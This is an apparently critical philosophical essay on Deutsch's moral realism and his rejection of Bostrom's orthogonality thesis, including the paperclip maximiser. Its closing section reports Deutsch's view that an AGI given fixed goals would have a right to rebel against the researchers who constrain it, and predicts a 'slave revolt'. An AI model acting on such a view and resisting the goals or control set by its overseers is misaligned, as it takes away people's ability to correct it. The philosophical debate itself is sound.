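# David Deutsch's moral realism and his rejection of the orthogonality thesis

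## Bostrom's thesis and Deutsch's theory of knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher Nick Bostrom disagree about whether a mind far more capable than ours must also have better values. Bostrom thinks it need not, and that a machine could outdo every human at planning and invention and still want only more paperclips. Deutsch holds that moral ideas are a kind of knowledge, so a mind that can create new knowledge can also find fault with its own aims and improve them. He thinks such minds would still be dangerous in the same way people are, but he denies that a mind with great creative power could have a goal it can never question.

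If Bostrom is right, nobody can count on a machine to become wise or kind as it becomes more capable, so its makers have to get its goals right themselves. On Deutsch's view, trying to fix the goals of such a mind in advance is both mistaken and cruel. The argument continues, and both men are on the 2026 speakers' list of the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme. Bostrom is listed for May, on life and purpose after superintelligence, and Deutsch for July, on the limitations of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

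### The orthogonality thesis

The standard wording of the orthogonality thesis comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This means that, in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" can be combined with "more or less any final goal". The thesis can be pictured as a graph with two axes at right angles, one for an agent's intelligence and the other for its final goal. Nearly every point on the graph represents an agent that could logically exist, and moving up the intelligence axis does not change the goal.

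A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Someone who takes a second job to pay for a child's schooling wants the job as a means and, presumably, the child's welfare for its own sake. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its intermediate aims constantly as it learns, but the agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is less likely to achieve a goal it has abandoned.

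Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which philosophers call instrumental rationality. He chose this meaning because it is narrower than what many people mean by being rational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with ordinary concern for his future pains and pleasures, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but the man could still be superb at working out how to get what he wants, which would make him highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

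If intelligence is defined this narrowly, the case for the thesis is short. A search for the best plan needs some goal to score the plans against, and the same kind of search can serve any goal. Bostrom also warns against judging by the minds we know. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, he says, yet their brains were nearly identical, and all human minds make up a small cluster in the space of possible minds. An artificial mind need not care about food, offspring, or anything else that evolved creatures tend to care about.

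The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy and with nobody in the way, so even without malice the machine would have reason to take the resources people live on, and the matter in their bodies too. Bostrom's other examples are a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates the digits of pi for ever. He thinks goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values.

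Bostrom qualifies the thesis by including "more or less" twice. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motives. An agent may also need to connect a goal to its decisions to count as having that goal, which takes processing power. And if an intelligent mind can modify itself and has "an urgent desire to be stupid", it might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom's claim is also about logical possibility, and he says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any chosen goal would be easy in practice.

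Bostrom compares his thesis with the view of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, that a belief cannot move anyone to act without an accompanying desire. Someone who believes a glass holds water will not drink from it unless they want water. If beliefs about what is good work the same way, a machine could learn every moral truth and have no motive to act on any of them. That would answer an obvious objection to the thesis, that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs and those beliefs bring certain motives.

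Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate on their own. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring them. Or its workings might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, even though it still steers the world towards some outcome. A critic who relies on the motivating power of moral beliefs has to rule out all three possibilities.

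### Conjecture, criticism and good explanations

Deutsch is a physicist, a visiting professor at Oxford and the founder of the quantum theory of computation. His 1985 paper gave the first full treatment of the universal quantum computer, a machine that could carry out any computation that any physical object can. Reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity* for *Physics Today*, Barnum (2012) counted this among "major and lasting contributions to science". In that book and the earlier *The Fabric of Reality*, his two works for general readers, Deutsch extends his ideas about science to a much wider range of questions.

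In *The Reach of Explanations*, the opening chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in saying that theories begin as guesses, and that observation then helps us choose between them. His example is our knowledge of what goes on in the core of a star. Nobody has been to a star, and we receive only a little light from one, so somebody first has to think of a dot in the sky as an enormous hot sphere. Deutsch rejects the empiricist view that we derive theories from the evidence of our senses, mostly by noticing that things repeat and expecting them to go on repeating.

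Deutsch uses calendars to show why repetition cannot be the source of knowledge. Before 2000, he had seen calendars thousands of times, and the year on them always began with "19". He still expected a "20" at midnight on 31 December 1999, because he had an explanation of how calendars work. We rely on explanations to predict which patterns will continue and which will break.

Deutsch holds that theories are guesses, and he thinks it is a mistake to ask what entitles us to believe any of them. He rejects what he calls justificationism, the idea that knowledge is genuine only when some authority or foundation stands behind it. In his view, empiricists made the senses into another false authority, after scripture and the ancients. He is instead a fallibilist, who holds that there are no authoritative sources of knowledge, that we should expect even our best theories to contain mistakes, and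 that knowledge grows when people look for the mistakes and correct them. He told the writer Sam Harris (2016), in the podcast *Surviving the Cosmos*, that "there's no such thing as a good reason for a belief". On this account, a theory that survives every criticism anyone can think of has not earned acceptance; it is only a theory that scientists have not discarded.

For Deutsch, criticism begins with a problem, which he defines as any conflict between ideas. The conflict may be between an observation and a theory, or between the way things are and the way we currently think they should be. Because this definition is so broad, his account covers moral questions as well as scientific ones from the start. He credits the same habit of criticism with the Enlightenment's progress in moral and political philosophy.

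Some guesses are hardly worth criticising in detail. In the Greek myth of the seasons, Hades, god of the underworld, carries off Persephone. A contract and a magic seed oblige her to return to him every year, and while she is away, her mother Demeter's sadness makes the world cold. The myth can be tested, and it fails, because Demeter's sadness should bring winter to the whole earth at once, yet Australia is warm when Greece is cold. But Deutsch thinks the myth has a more basic flaw. The storyteller could have had Persephone escape and take revenge on Hades each spring, and the story would have explained the seasons just as well. A Greek who heard about Australia could easily have patched the myth by saying that the warmth Demeter drives away from herself goes elsewhere.

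The modern explanation of the seasons is that the earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and receives its light more directly. Each part of this explanation is needed. If the moon took the place of the sun, it would no longer explain the seasons. If the seasons had turned out to be the same all over the planet, its defenders "would have had nowhere to go". Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary in this way while still accounting for the facts. He adds that good explanations have reach, meaning that they apply beyond the problems they were created to solve, to an extent their creators cannot choose. Astronomers first proposed the tilt to explain the sun's changing height in the sky, but it also explains the midnight sun and holds for planets that nobody will ever see.

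Deutsch offers no measure of how hard an explanation is to vary. He says simplicity is not the test, since "Demeter did it" is a very simple explanation of the seasons, yet anyone can swap in another god. The judgment is obvious in that case, but it is likely to be less obvious in fields where no experiment can help to choose between rival explanations. Ethics seems to be one of those fields.

### People, AI and AGI

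Deutsch uses the word "person" for anything that can create explanatory knowledge, whatever its body is made of. He told the magazine Nautilus that any beings elsewhere in the universe who can create new explanations are "like us in the most important way".

Deutsch thinks a computer program could be a person too, because computation is universal. With enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as you like. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012), he calls such a program an artificial general intelligence (AGI) and says it would be a person by definition, since a program that lacked any of people's cognitive abilities would not qualify. Human brains are universal as well, so, as he explained to Harris, better programs could differ from us only in their speed, their memory and the quality of their knowledge.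 He expects better technology to increase people's speed and memory too. He therefore thinks that we could, in principle, follow the thoughts of even a far more capable mind.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reserves the word "AI" for programs that serve a goal somebody else has fixed, and uses chess to explain how they differ from an AGI. A chess engine looks for a line of play that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. There are far too many possible continuations to search them all, and every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program more tightly to the branches likely to lead to its goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose not to. Halfway through a game it might play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. The engine cannot have such ideas, and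 it plays well because its designers have excluded them. Deutsch concludes that giving an AI more and more fixed abilities will not produce an AGI. An AGI has "no specifiable functionality", meaning nobody can write down beforehand what would count as a successful output.

In the conversation with Harris, Deutsch says "AIs" for what he elsewhere calls AGIs. When he says there that they "are people", he means programs that create knowledge, not chess engines. Technology companies tend to use "AGI" differently, for a system that can do most of the work humans do, without implying that it chooses its own goals.

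In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker put Hume's point to Deutsch. If a system's goals are independent of its intelligence, Pinker asked, why should a powerful computer care whether it was a slave? "I wouldn't call it general", Deutsch said of a machine that did not care. A critic may feel that Deutsch is winning by definition. If "AGI" simply means a program that picks its own goals, nothing follows about a powerful machine of some other kind. Deutsch's answer works only if a program with fixed goals cannot be creative. He believes this, and told Pinker that creativity and obedience contradict each other.

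Deutsch has continued to make this distinction. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed a test in which a future GPT-8 solved the problem of quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had reached the solution. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, though it seems the solution alone would not have been enough for him.

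### What moral realism leaves open

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. A realist about the wrongness of slavery thinks that it was wrong even in societies that approved of it, and that the people who came to oppose it had discovered this. Deutsch defines relativism as the view that statements in a given field cannot be objectively true or false, and that we can judge them only by a cultural or other arbitrary standard. He is a realist about both morality and beauty.

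Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts, and even if anybody who fully comprehends them must be motivated to act on them. A superintelligence might be excellent at getting what it wants and yet lack the faculty needed to comprehend those facts. It would be like Parfit's man, whose indifference to what happens to him on future Tuesdays doesn't make him worse at planning.

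Some people hold both moral realism and the orthogonality thesis. Harris argues for moral realism, and is exasperated by physicists who will not say that slaveholders are wrong. In the same conversation, he worries that a superintelligence might prefer using the atoms in our bodies for something else to keeping us alive. That worry makes little sense unless something can be very intelligent without having good values.

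So a realist who wants to reject Bostrom's thesis needs a further premise, and Deutsch looks for his in the theory of knowledge. He holds that every thinking being, human or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by conjecture and criticism. If that is true, and if moral knowledge also grows this way, then moral thinking requires no separate faculty that a highly intelligent machine might lack.

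## Why Deutsch thinks morality and beauty are objective

Deutsch's arguments for moral realism are scattered across two books, a short essay and many interviews. Some are only replies to the claim that moral knowledge is impossible. In the most ambitious one, he tries to derive a moral rule, and with it the wrongness of slavery, from the theory of knowledge.

### From "is" to "ought"

Hume pointed out that statements about how things are never logically entail how they ought to be. Somebody could know everything that happens to slaves and still say that slavery is fine without contradicting themselves. Deutsch accepts this in *How are moral assertions connected with the world of facts?* (2002), a short essay for the website Edge, but he rejects the conclusion many people draw from it, that morality lies outside the domain of reason. He calls that attitude "dogmatic despair" and thinks that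 anyone who adopts it must either embrace unreason or try to live without making moral judgements.

Deutsch thinks that factual and moral assertions are logically independent, but factual and moral explanations are not. Deep Dish's *Book Review* of *The Beginning of Infinity* repeats the book's example of a slave who writes a bestseller. The bestseller would not logically disprove the claim that Providence intends black people to be slaves. But people who believed that claim also explained it by what they thought black people were like and why slavery suited them, and the bestseller would have made that explanation much harder to maintain. Something similar happened in 1845, when Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, published his autobiography. A white acquaintance from Maryland responded that Douglass could not have written it.

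Deutsch goes further in the Edge essay and guesses that no true explanation is entirely disconnected from any other, so right values are connected with true factual theories and wrong values with false ones. Writing soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he mentions the tens of millions of people who believed that the Israeli secret service had carried them out. He thinks this factual mistake reflected a moral one. He also mentions creationists, who have trouble even understanding the theory of evolution. His example of right values being connected with true theories is Galileo, whose search for the truth about astronomy forced him to question the Church's moral authority.

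These examples support a weaker claim than the general principle. The Church had tied its authority to claims about the heavens, so a discovery that contradicted them could damage that authority. People who support a bad cause often need false beliefs to make it look good. But someone who feels no need for an excuse can be cruel with accurate beliefs, and a torturer needs accurate beliefs about pain.

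Cruel regimes have also done good science. Nazi Germany used concentration camp prisoners to build the first long-range ballistic missile, and the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit. Deutsch does not discuss such cases in the essay, but he would probably reply that both regimes damaged their own science, since Nazi physicists campaigned against relativity as "Jewish physics" and Stalin's government suppressed genetics. He could add that the Nazis' reasons for persecuting people were full of factual falsehoods. These points make his principle plausible as a tendency across a whole culture over a long period. But the rocket engineers still got their physics right, so doing good science does not give everyone good values.

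### Science has no foundation either

*Baggini vs. Krauss on science, philosophy, and morality* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012) reports a debate in which the philosopher Julian Baggini said that "no factual discovery could ever settle a question of right or wrong". Deutsch could agree, and add that no observation settles a scientific question in that sense either. He told Harris that if moral knowledge were impossible because it cannot be derived from the senses, scientific knowledge would be impossible too. He said that "we're after explaining", not deducing, and he thinks it is unfair to demand of ethics a kind of derivation that science manages without.

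Alan Forrester, an admirer of Deutsch and Popper, defends the same position in *Sam Harris, Popper and Morality* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2013). Popper had argued that we cannot derive morality from facts, because people can see the same facts and reach different moral judgements. Forrester agrees, but says nobody can derive the laws of physics from facts either. In both fields, people use facts to criticise ideas they have already guessed. He also thinks a finished scientific code of ethics would end all progress, because it could not include ideas that nobody has had yet.

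Physicists can test their theories by experiment. Einstein's theory predicted how far starlight would bend as it passed the sun, and astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919. Nobody can do the equivalent for two rival theories of justice, but Deutsch told Naval in *David Deutsch* (2023) that knowledge can grow in morality even without physical reality to test it against. He reserves the word "experiment" for a test between rival explanations, and thinks such tests are rare even in science. When Henry Cavendish measured the strength of gravity in a laboratory, he had no rival to Newton's theory in mind, so Deutsch calls that a measurement. Most ideas fail before any experiment, when somebody takes them seriously and works out what follows. For example, a solipsist who thinks the world is a dream still has to explain why a stranger in the dream is wearing a yellow suit that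 the dreamer never thought of.

Deutsch tried this kind of criticism on utilitarianism in *The Fabric of Reality*, in a passage that The Millennial Star's *What is Morality?* quotes at length. Utilitarians say the right action is the one that produces the most happiness or, in some versions, the one that best satisfies people's preferences. Deutsch objects that we choose our preferences, and that we give moral explanations when we change them. If some master preference controlled all these changes, it could not itself change, and morality would be a fixed inborn urge. This is a real criticism that needs no experiment, but it does not settle the argument, because a utilitarian who cares about happiness rather than preferences can ask whether a change in preferences made people happier.

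The comparison with science shows that lacking a foundation is not a good reason to reject moral knowledge, but it does not establish that criticism brings our moral ideas closer to the truth. Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, says in *Objective Morality II* that morality is just as objective as mathematics. Mathematicians also get by without experiments, but they nearly always agree on whether a proof works. Two people could know the same biology and each be perfectly consistent, yet one might think the suffering of animals matters as much as ours while the other thinks it hardly matters. Deutsch would presumably say that one of them has an explanation that is easier to vary, but to decide which one, they would have to make the same kind of moral judgements they disagree about.

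### The rule about correcting mistakes

In the conversation with Harris, Deutsch offers a piece of moral knowledge as well as a defence of its possibility. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. All knowledge is conjecture and open to improvement, and moral knowledge is no exception.
2. An institution that suppresses the growth of moral knowledge can be right only if somebody already knows the final truth.
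3. Nobody does.
4. Such institutions are therefore immoral, and protecting the means of improving knowledge matters more than any particular piece of knowledge.

Deutsch says this directly implies that slavery is an abomination, even without the premise that all humans are equal. He does not spell out the last step, but his reasoning is probably that slaves are people and so can create knowledge, yet slavery forces them to act on their owner's ideas even when they disagree, and their criticism is ignored. Harris says in *Finding Our Way* that Deutsch's account of why it is wrong to coerce people connects directly to his view of how knowledge accumulates.

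Deutsch has asked, in a line that Quotewise collects, whether the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes could be "the only moral imperative". Hall calls this duty a new basis for morality. Deutsch keeps the older moral theories as sources of criticism that people can use when deciding what to do next.

The derivation seems to have a gap, because the fact that all my moral ideas may be mistaken does not imply that I ought to find the mistakes. A person who did not care whether moral ideas improved could accept that all of them are fallible and still see nothing wrong with an institution that stopped them from changing. Deutsch appears to assume that knowledge ought to grow, which is already a value judgment.

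Deutsch would probably say that he never promised to deduce values from premises that contain none. He could give a better reply, which is that anyone who sincerely makes a moral claim wants to be right about it, and if they admit that they may be wrong, they have a reason to protect whatever could show them their mistake. This argument works against a slaveholder who says slavery is just, but not against one who finds slavery profitable and makes no moral claim.

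The same gap appeared in a Twitter exchange in December 2020. Deutsch had written that a theory of human relationships on which one should enslave people is false, and that this was separate from whether he would like slavery or act on it. The blogger Roko Mijic asked how an impartial alien would work out whether that statement was true. For the most impartial alien possible, he suggested a mind that had formed by chance from random matter and had never met another. Deutsch replied that it might begin by guessing that the best way to facilitate knowledge creation was to set up, between itself and the minds it had just met, "the same traditions of criticism and consent" that already operated inside its own.

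This answer is ingenious because the alien needs no human sympathies and gets its first idea about how to treat others from the way it thinks. But Deutsch's alien already wants to create knowledge. An alien that wanted only to be left alone would have no obvious reason to take his advice. Deutsch might say that a mind with no interest in knowledge could not think creatively, but then his argument would rest on a theory about minds as well as on fallibility.

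Slavery has also coexisted with open criticism. Classical Athens had a remarkable tradition of public argument, and it had many slaves. Deutsch would likely answer that the Athenians would have learnt more if they had listened to the people they enslaved. That is probably true, but it is a strange explanation of why enslaving them was wrong, because a slaveholder wrongs a slave who has no original ideas just as much as one who might have been a great astronomer. In June 2021, after a Twitter user suggested that Deutsch objected to slavery because slaves eventually rebel, he answered that his objection was moral and that "People have rights." He may think rights are the best way to protect error correction, but his answer sounds more like a separate conviction than something he derived from his rule.

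### Well-being as a conclusion

Harris is a different sort of moral realist. In *Facts & Values* (2024), he restates the view from his book *The Moral Landscape* that questions of human values have right and wrong answers. He starts from the premise that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad, if anything is, and he thinks morality consists in finding our way from that misery to better states. Deutsch agrees that such misery is bad, but told Harris that human well-being "can be a conclusion, not an axiom". He considers it a good approximation in most practical situations but not an absolute truth, and says he can imagine situations in which it would be right for the whole human race to commit suicide.

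Deutsch distrusts axioms because people tend to put them beyond criticism. He also thinks we know very little about what well-being could be. In a second conversation, which *On the theory on mind pleasure vs joy* partly transcribes, Harris imagined a perfect experience machine that could produce any conscious state on demand. Deutsch objected that our knowledge will always be limited, so the machine could offer only the states we already knew about, and most would remain undiscovered. In the first conversation he had pictured a civilisation a million times better off than ours, in which nobody really suffers and everybody repeats the same rituals, and said it seemed to him "like hell".

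Harris can account for that case. He pictures well-being as a landscape with many peaks, where people comfortable on a low peak may not know there are higher ones. He and Deutsch would probably agree about most real societies, but they disagree about why a stagnant one is bad. Harris thinks it is bad because its members are missing better experiences, whereas Deutsch thinks suppressing new ideas is wrong in itself.

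A commenter on Forrester's post asks why knowledge should come first when we care about it because it helps us avoid suffering and get closer to well-being. Forrester replies with the famines under Soviet rule that starved millions of people. Nobody could have understood what had gone wrong by studying the victims' brains, because the causes lay in political economy. He is right that people need knowledge to prevent suffering, but the commenter had already said so. The example shows that knowledge is indispensable as a means, but not that it matters more than the people it helps.

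Some readers find this side of Deutsch alarming. One commenter on a *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong suggests that, on his view, it would be no loss if half the world died, provided that enough people survived to carry on the knowledge. Another commenter protests that this grossly misinterprets him. The protest seems fair, since Deutsch says that people have rights. But this defence again relies on rights, and it is not clear that they follow from the rule about correcting mistakes.

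Cruelty to animals is another problem for the view that the rule is the whole of ethics. A person who tortures a dog destroys no means of correcting mistakes, at least if dogs cannot create explanations, but most people would still call it wrong. The rule is much more plausible as one important moral truth among several.

### Why flowers are beautiful

Deutsch's case for objective beauty begins with our liking for flowers, which also seems to need an explanation. As Pérez recounts in *Is beauty a criterion of truth?* (2023), flowers evolved to attract pollinators while pollinators evolved to find flowers. This explains why bees like flowers but not why we do, since we get nothing from them comparable to a bee's nectar. Deutsch thinks we like them because they really are beautiful. He accepts that much of our taste is subjective, but thinks part of it is objective.

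The argument depends on a difference between signals within a species and signals between species. Peacocks and peahens share most of their genes, so the male's tail and the female's taste for it can evolve together, and the result can be arbitrary. A plant and an insect have no such shared standard. The plant also needs a signal that is hard to forge, because otherwise a plant without nectar could copy it and attract the same insects. Deutsch thinks the best way for evolution to solve both problems was to use objective standards of beauty, which very different creatures can recognise. Humans can recognise them too, although flowers did not evolve to attract us.

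Deep Dish, who finds most of the book exciting, thinks this is its weakest section and prefers Pinker's comparison of music to cheesecake. Cheesecake delights us because sugar and fat were scarce and valuable to our ancestors, and no one concludes that it is objectively delicious. Our pleasure in flowers could be a by-product of the same kind. Pérez reports work by several biologists that lends some support to this idea. Humans share much of the brain machinery behind aesthetic pleasure with other mammals, and perhaps with birds and reptiles. One proposal is that it first evolved for judging food and mates. Symmetrical shapes and strong contrasts may simply be easy for many kinds of nervous system to pick out and remember.

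Flower signals are also easier to forge than Deutsch's argument requires. Many orchids offer no nectar and attract pollinators by resembling flowers that do. The bee orchid imitates the look and smell of a female bee, and males try to mate with it. Some flowers smell of rotting meat. Symmetrical Data Security (2022) mentions such a flower as a problem for the theory that we like flowers because they surprise us, but it is awkward for Deutsch as well, because its signal succeeds with insects and disgusts us. Deutsch might reply that flies were already looking for meat, so the plant could borrow an existing standard and didn't need an objective one. But a critic can say the same about bees, which may have had their own tastes before there were flowers to satisfy them.

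The ornithologist Richard Prum, in *Duck Sex, Aesthetic Evolution, and the Origin of Beauty* (2014), argues that animals' subjective experiences are a vital source of selection and explain why flowers, birdsong and plumage look and sound as they do. If he is right, pollinators' tastes helped to shape flowers, and could have done so without matching an objective standard of beauty. Bees also see ultraviolet markings on many flowers that humans can't see.

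None of this rules out objective beauty. Deep Dish argues that aliens might well prefer a Monet to a child's scribble, because features such as symmetry and rhythm give any artist more to work with than random noise does. But the flowers are poor evidence, since we should expect bees and humans to share a liking for them if both have some of the same perceptual biases. Deutsch's moral realism does not depend on this argument.

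### The evolutionary challenge to moral realism

If evolution can explain our taste for flowers without objective beauty, perhaps it can explain our moral convictions without moral truth. Charles Darwin imagined that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Philosophers call the modern version of this idea an evolutionary debunking argument, and Sharon Street is its best-known defender. Natural selection influenced what we value by favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those attitudes were true. If moral truths exist independently of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had pushed us towards them. A realist must either explain the coincidence or admit that our moral beliefs are probably unreliable.

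Deutsch comes closest to a reply in a passage of *The Fabric of Reality* quoted by The Millennial Star. He argues against the view that talk of right and wrong merely disguises inborn urges or social conditioning. It is hard, he says, to think of an inborn behaviour, from eating to avoiding pain, that nobody has ever overridden for moral reasons, and people rebel against their conditioning even more often. He allows that there might be a gene for overriding genes, but argues that it would not explain how we choose what to do instead, or what we mean when we say that we were right to rebel.

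This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that our genes dictate our morals. It is less effective against Street's argument, which does not depend on that claim. A monk who gives up sex may be overriding one evolved attitude with another, such as loyalty to a group.

A follower of Popper can go further and deny that the origin of an idea matters. The debunker objects that our moral beliefs did not come from a reliable source, but Deutsch thinks no beliefs do. Our ideas about the physical world began with senses that evolved for finding food and avoiding predators, and people corrected those ideas until they had astronomy. If moral ideas began as inherited prejudices, people can correct them in the same way. The debunker will answer that astronomers had telescopes and could check their guesses against something independent of their prejudices. In ethics we seem able to criticise some inherited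 attitudes only by relying on others, so we could end up with values that are consistent but entirely wrong.

Here the rule about correcting mistakes is more useful to Deutsch than any intuition about happiness or fairness. He gets it from a theory about how knowledge grows, and it does not look like an inherited prejudice. By his account, nearly all societies have suppressed new ideas throughout our species' existence, so evolution does not seem to have given us much love of criticism. A debunker could still trace our wish to find the truth to our ancestors' curiosity, which was often useful to them. Deutsch would say that a useful origin does not make the wish a mistake.

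## Why Deutsch thinks an AGI would revise its own goals

Deutsch has never set out his case against Bostrom as a formal argument, but the parts are all in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* and his first conversation with Harris. Put together, they look something like this:

1. An AGI can create explanations.
2. Creating explanations takes conjecture and criticism, and no idea can be off limits beforehand.
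3. Goals are ideas, so an AGI can criticise its own goals and replace them.
4. Moral ideas can be better or worse, and criticism can improve them.
5. So an AGI can improve its values, and other people can persuade it to.

Deutsch defines an AGI as able to create explanations, and as a moral realist he holds that moral ideas can be better or worse. Many people who accept both points still agree with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Deutsch's argument therefore depends mostly on whether a creative mind must be able to question everything, including its own goals.

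### A search with no fixed goal

Deutsch starts with imitation. A child watches an adult cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To copy this, the child has to guess what the groove and the kindling are for, and correct the guesses that turn out wrong. Deutsch thinks Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical method for adjusting confidence in a hypothesis as evidence comes in, is not enough for this, because it can only choose among or fine-tune guesses that someone has already thought of.

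Deutsch accepts that the quest for understanding is a kind of search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively. A chess engine can cope with a similarly large space because its designers have defined checkmate for it. But nobody can define a correct theory of gravity before somebody has thought of it. Deutsch concludes that objectives are "ideas like any others", which people create during the search and keep improving.

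Deutsch says that if an AGI chose its moves as a chess engine does, each branch would have to come with the prospect of reward or the threat of punishment. He thinks this is exactly the wrong way to look for a better goal. An AGI could get better at chess because it enjoyed playing. It could borrow ideas from its other interests, or try to win with an amusing arrangement of pieces, as grandmasters occasionally do.

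The example shows that a mind could treat winning as optional, but not that it must do so to have new ideas. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, and grandmasters adopted some of its ideas, such as advancing a rook's pawn up the board early in the game. The program's only goal was to win, and it could not change that goal. Deutsch could say that the program only found good moves and that the grandmasters worked out why they were good, but it beat its opponents whether or not it understood its moves.

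Examples from science do not settle the matter either. Johannes Kepler first tried to explain the spacing of the planets with a nest of cubes, pyramids and other regular solids, and later discovered that their orbits are ellipses. His idea of what a solution would look like changed greatly. But his goal was always to understand God's design, so Bostrom could say that Kepler had only changed his means.

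### Morality without bedrock

When Harris brought up the paperclip maximiser, Deutsch replied that the idea depends on a mistaken picture of morality, in which a person's values form a hierarchy. Each value gets its authority from a deeper one, down to a "bedrock" that nothing in the system can change, because there is nothing deeper to judge it by. People often imagine that human bedrock consists of sex, eating and so on, and that everything else we want is a disguised version of these. Deutsch objected that "knowledge can't possibly exist like that".

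Deutsch thinks we start changing our inborn desires and aversions as soon as we are born, and his favourite example is parachuting. We have an inborn fear of heights, but a parachutist understands that the parachute will probably work, and this understanding turns the urge to avoid a precipice into the fun of going over it. Harris added that hardly any man spends his life donating to sperm banks, although his genes would benefit.

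These are good examples against the idea that our inborn urges decide what we want from life. A defender of Bostrom might reply that the parachutist always liked excitement and learned a fairly safe way to get it, in which case a belief changed but the final goal did not. Deutsch would probably answer that anyone can invent a hidden final goal after the event. By his standard, an explanation that would fit any behaviour is a bad one because it is easy to vary.

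Deutsch also has to explain how a mind could judge a new goal to be better than its old one. If it judges by some further goal, that goal seems to be a fixed foundation. Deutsch told Harris that moral ideas need no basis, only "modes of criticism", and that the criteria people use to criticise are also open to criticism. Suppose a man grows up believing that family honour comes before everything. He sees how this belief harms a sister he loves, and his love for her makes him doubt it. Years later, a sense of fairness makes him doubt whether he should always favour his relatives. He has used one value to criticise another each time, without any single value serving as the standard throughout.

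This seems to me a realistic account of how people change, but it works because the man had several values that could conflict. Deutsch defines a problem as a conflict between ideas. A paperclip maximiser would have many problems about wire but perhaps none about whether paperclips matter. It might understand the suggestion that they are pointless and still have no reason to accept it, much as a loving parent can understand the idea of not caring about their children without being tempted by it.

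Deutsch adds that nobody could prove, without running an AGI, what it will never think, even if they knew its initial state. That would make its thoughts unpredictable, but its aims might still be easy to predict. For example, an amateur playing a strong chess engine can't predict its next move but can be confident that it will win.

To rule out the paperclip maximiser, Deutsch therefore needs the stronger claim that a mind with one unquestionable goal could not pursue it very creatively. He takes his evidence from prehistory.

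### Static societies as evidence

For hundreds of thousands of years, our ancestors' lives hardly changed from one generation to the next. Deutsch told Harris progress was so slow that geologists cannot distinguish artefacts made within ten thousand years of each other. Yet he thinks these people were as capable of creative thought as we are. Their children must have been full of ideas and criticism, or they could not have learned a language.

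His explanation is that they lived in static societies, cultures that survive by suppressing new ideas. Customs last when each generation copies them faithfully, which people trying to improve them don't do. So the customs that survived were those that came with effective ways of stopping children from wanting to change anything. Deutsch imagines a "finely tuned oppression" in which the only morality was obedience, and people cooperated only to win rewards and avoid punishments. By the time children grew up, they "had in effect been reduced to AIs". They could carry out their culture's routines with great skill but could not solve problems the routines did not cover.

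This is also his direct answer to Bostrom. The one time thinking is known to have started, he says, something went horribly wrong, and the result was stagnation instead of a planet turned into paperclips. He expects a failed AGI project to end the same way. In his view, the more anyone forces a person's creativity in a single direction, the worse that person becomes at dealing with the unforeseen.

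Deutsch infers most of this oppression from the lack of progress, which has other possible explanations. Small, scattered groups may lose a skill whenever the few people who have it die. He argues that population has never been the biggest factor, since ancient Athens achieved so much more than the rest of the world at the time. But the Athenians had writing and traded with cities across the Mediterranean, so their success is weak evidence about bands of a few dozen people in the Ice Age.

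Even if Deutsch is right about prehistory, a static society is a poor model of a paperclip maximiser. Static societies suppressed nearly every new idea, whereas the maximiser would need to reject only the idea that paperclips might not matter. It would still adopt better ways of making them, such as improvements in metallurgy.

People who do creative work for a purpose they cannot challenge are a closer comparison. Under Stalin, the Soviet secret police ran design offices staffed by prisoners, and Andrei Tupolev led the design of a successful bomber in one of them. Deutsch could fairly reply that Tupolev could still think freely in prison, and that he had loved aircraft long before his arrest. If so, history contains no example of a mind that was unable to question one goal but free to question everything else, and we cannot infer from the static societies how creative such a mind would be.

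### Slaves, children and criminals

Deutsch thinks forcing goals on an AGI would be wrong even if it worked. He doesn't object to building chess engines, but he thinks deliberately giving an AGI a compulsion to play chess is as immoral as raising a child to be mentally unable to choose a path in life. In his view, such an AGI would have the same right to rebel as a slave or a victim of brainwashing, and sooner or later some would rebel. He told Harris that AI researchers who look for ways to shackle these minds are making a slave revolt very likely.

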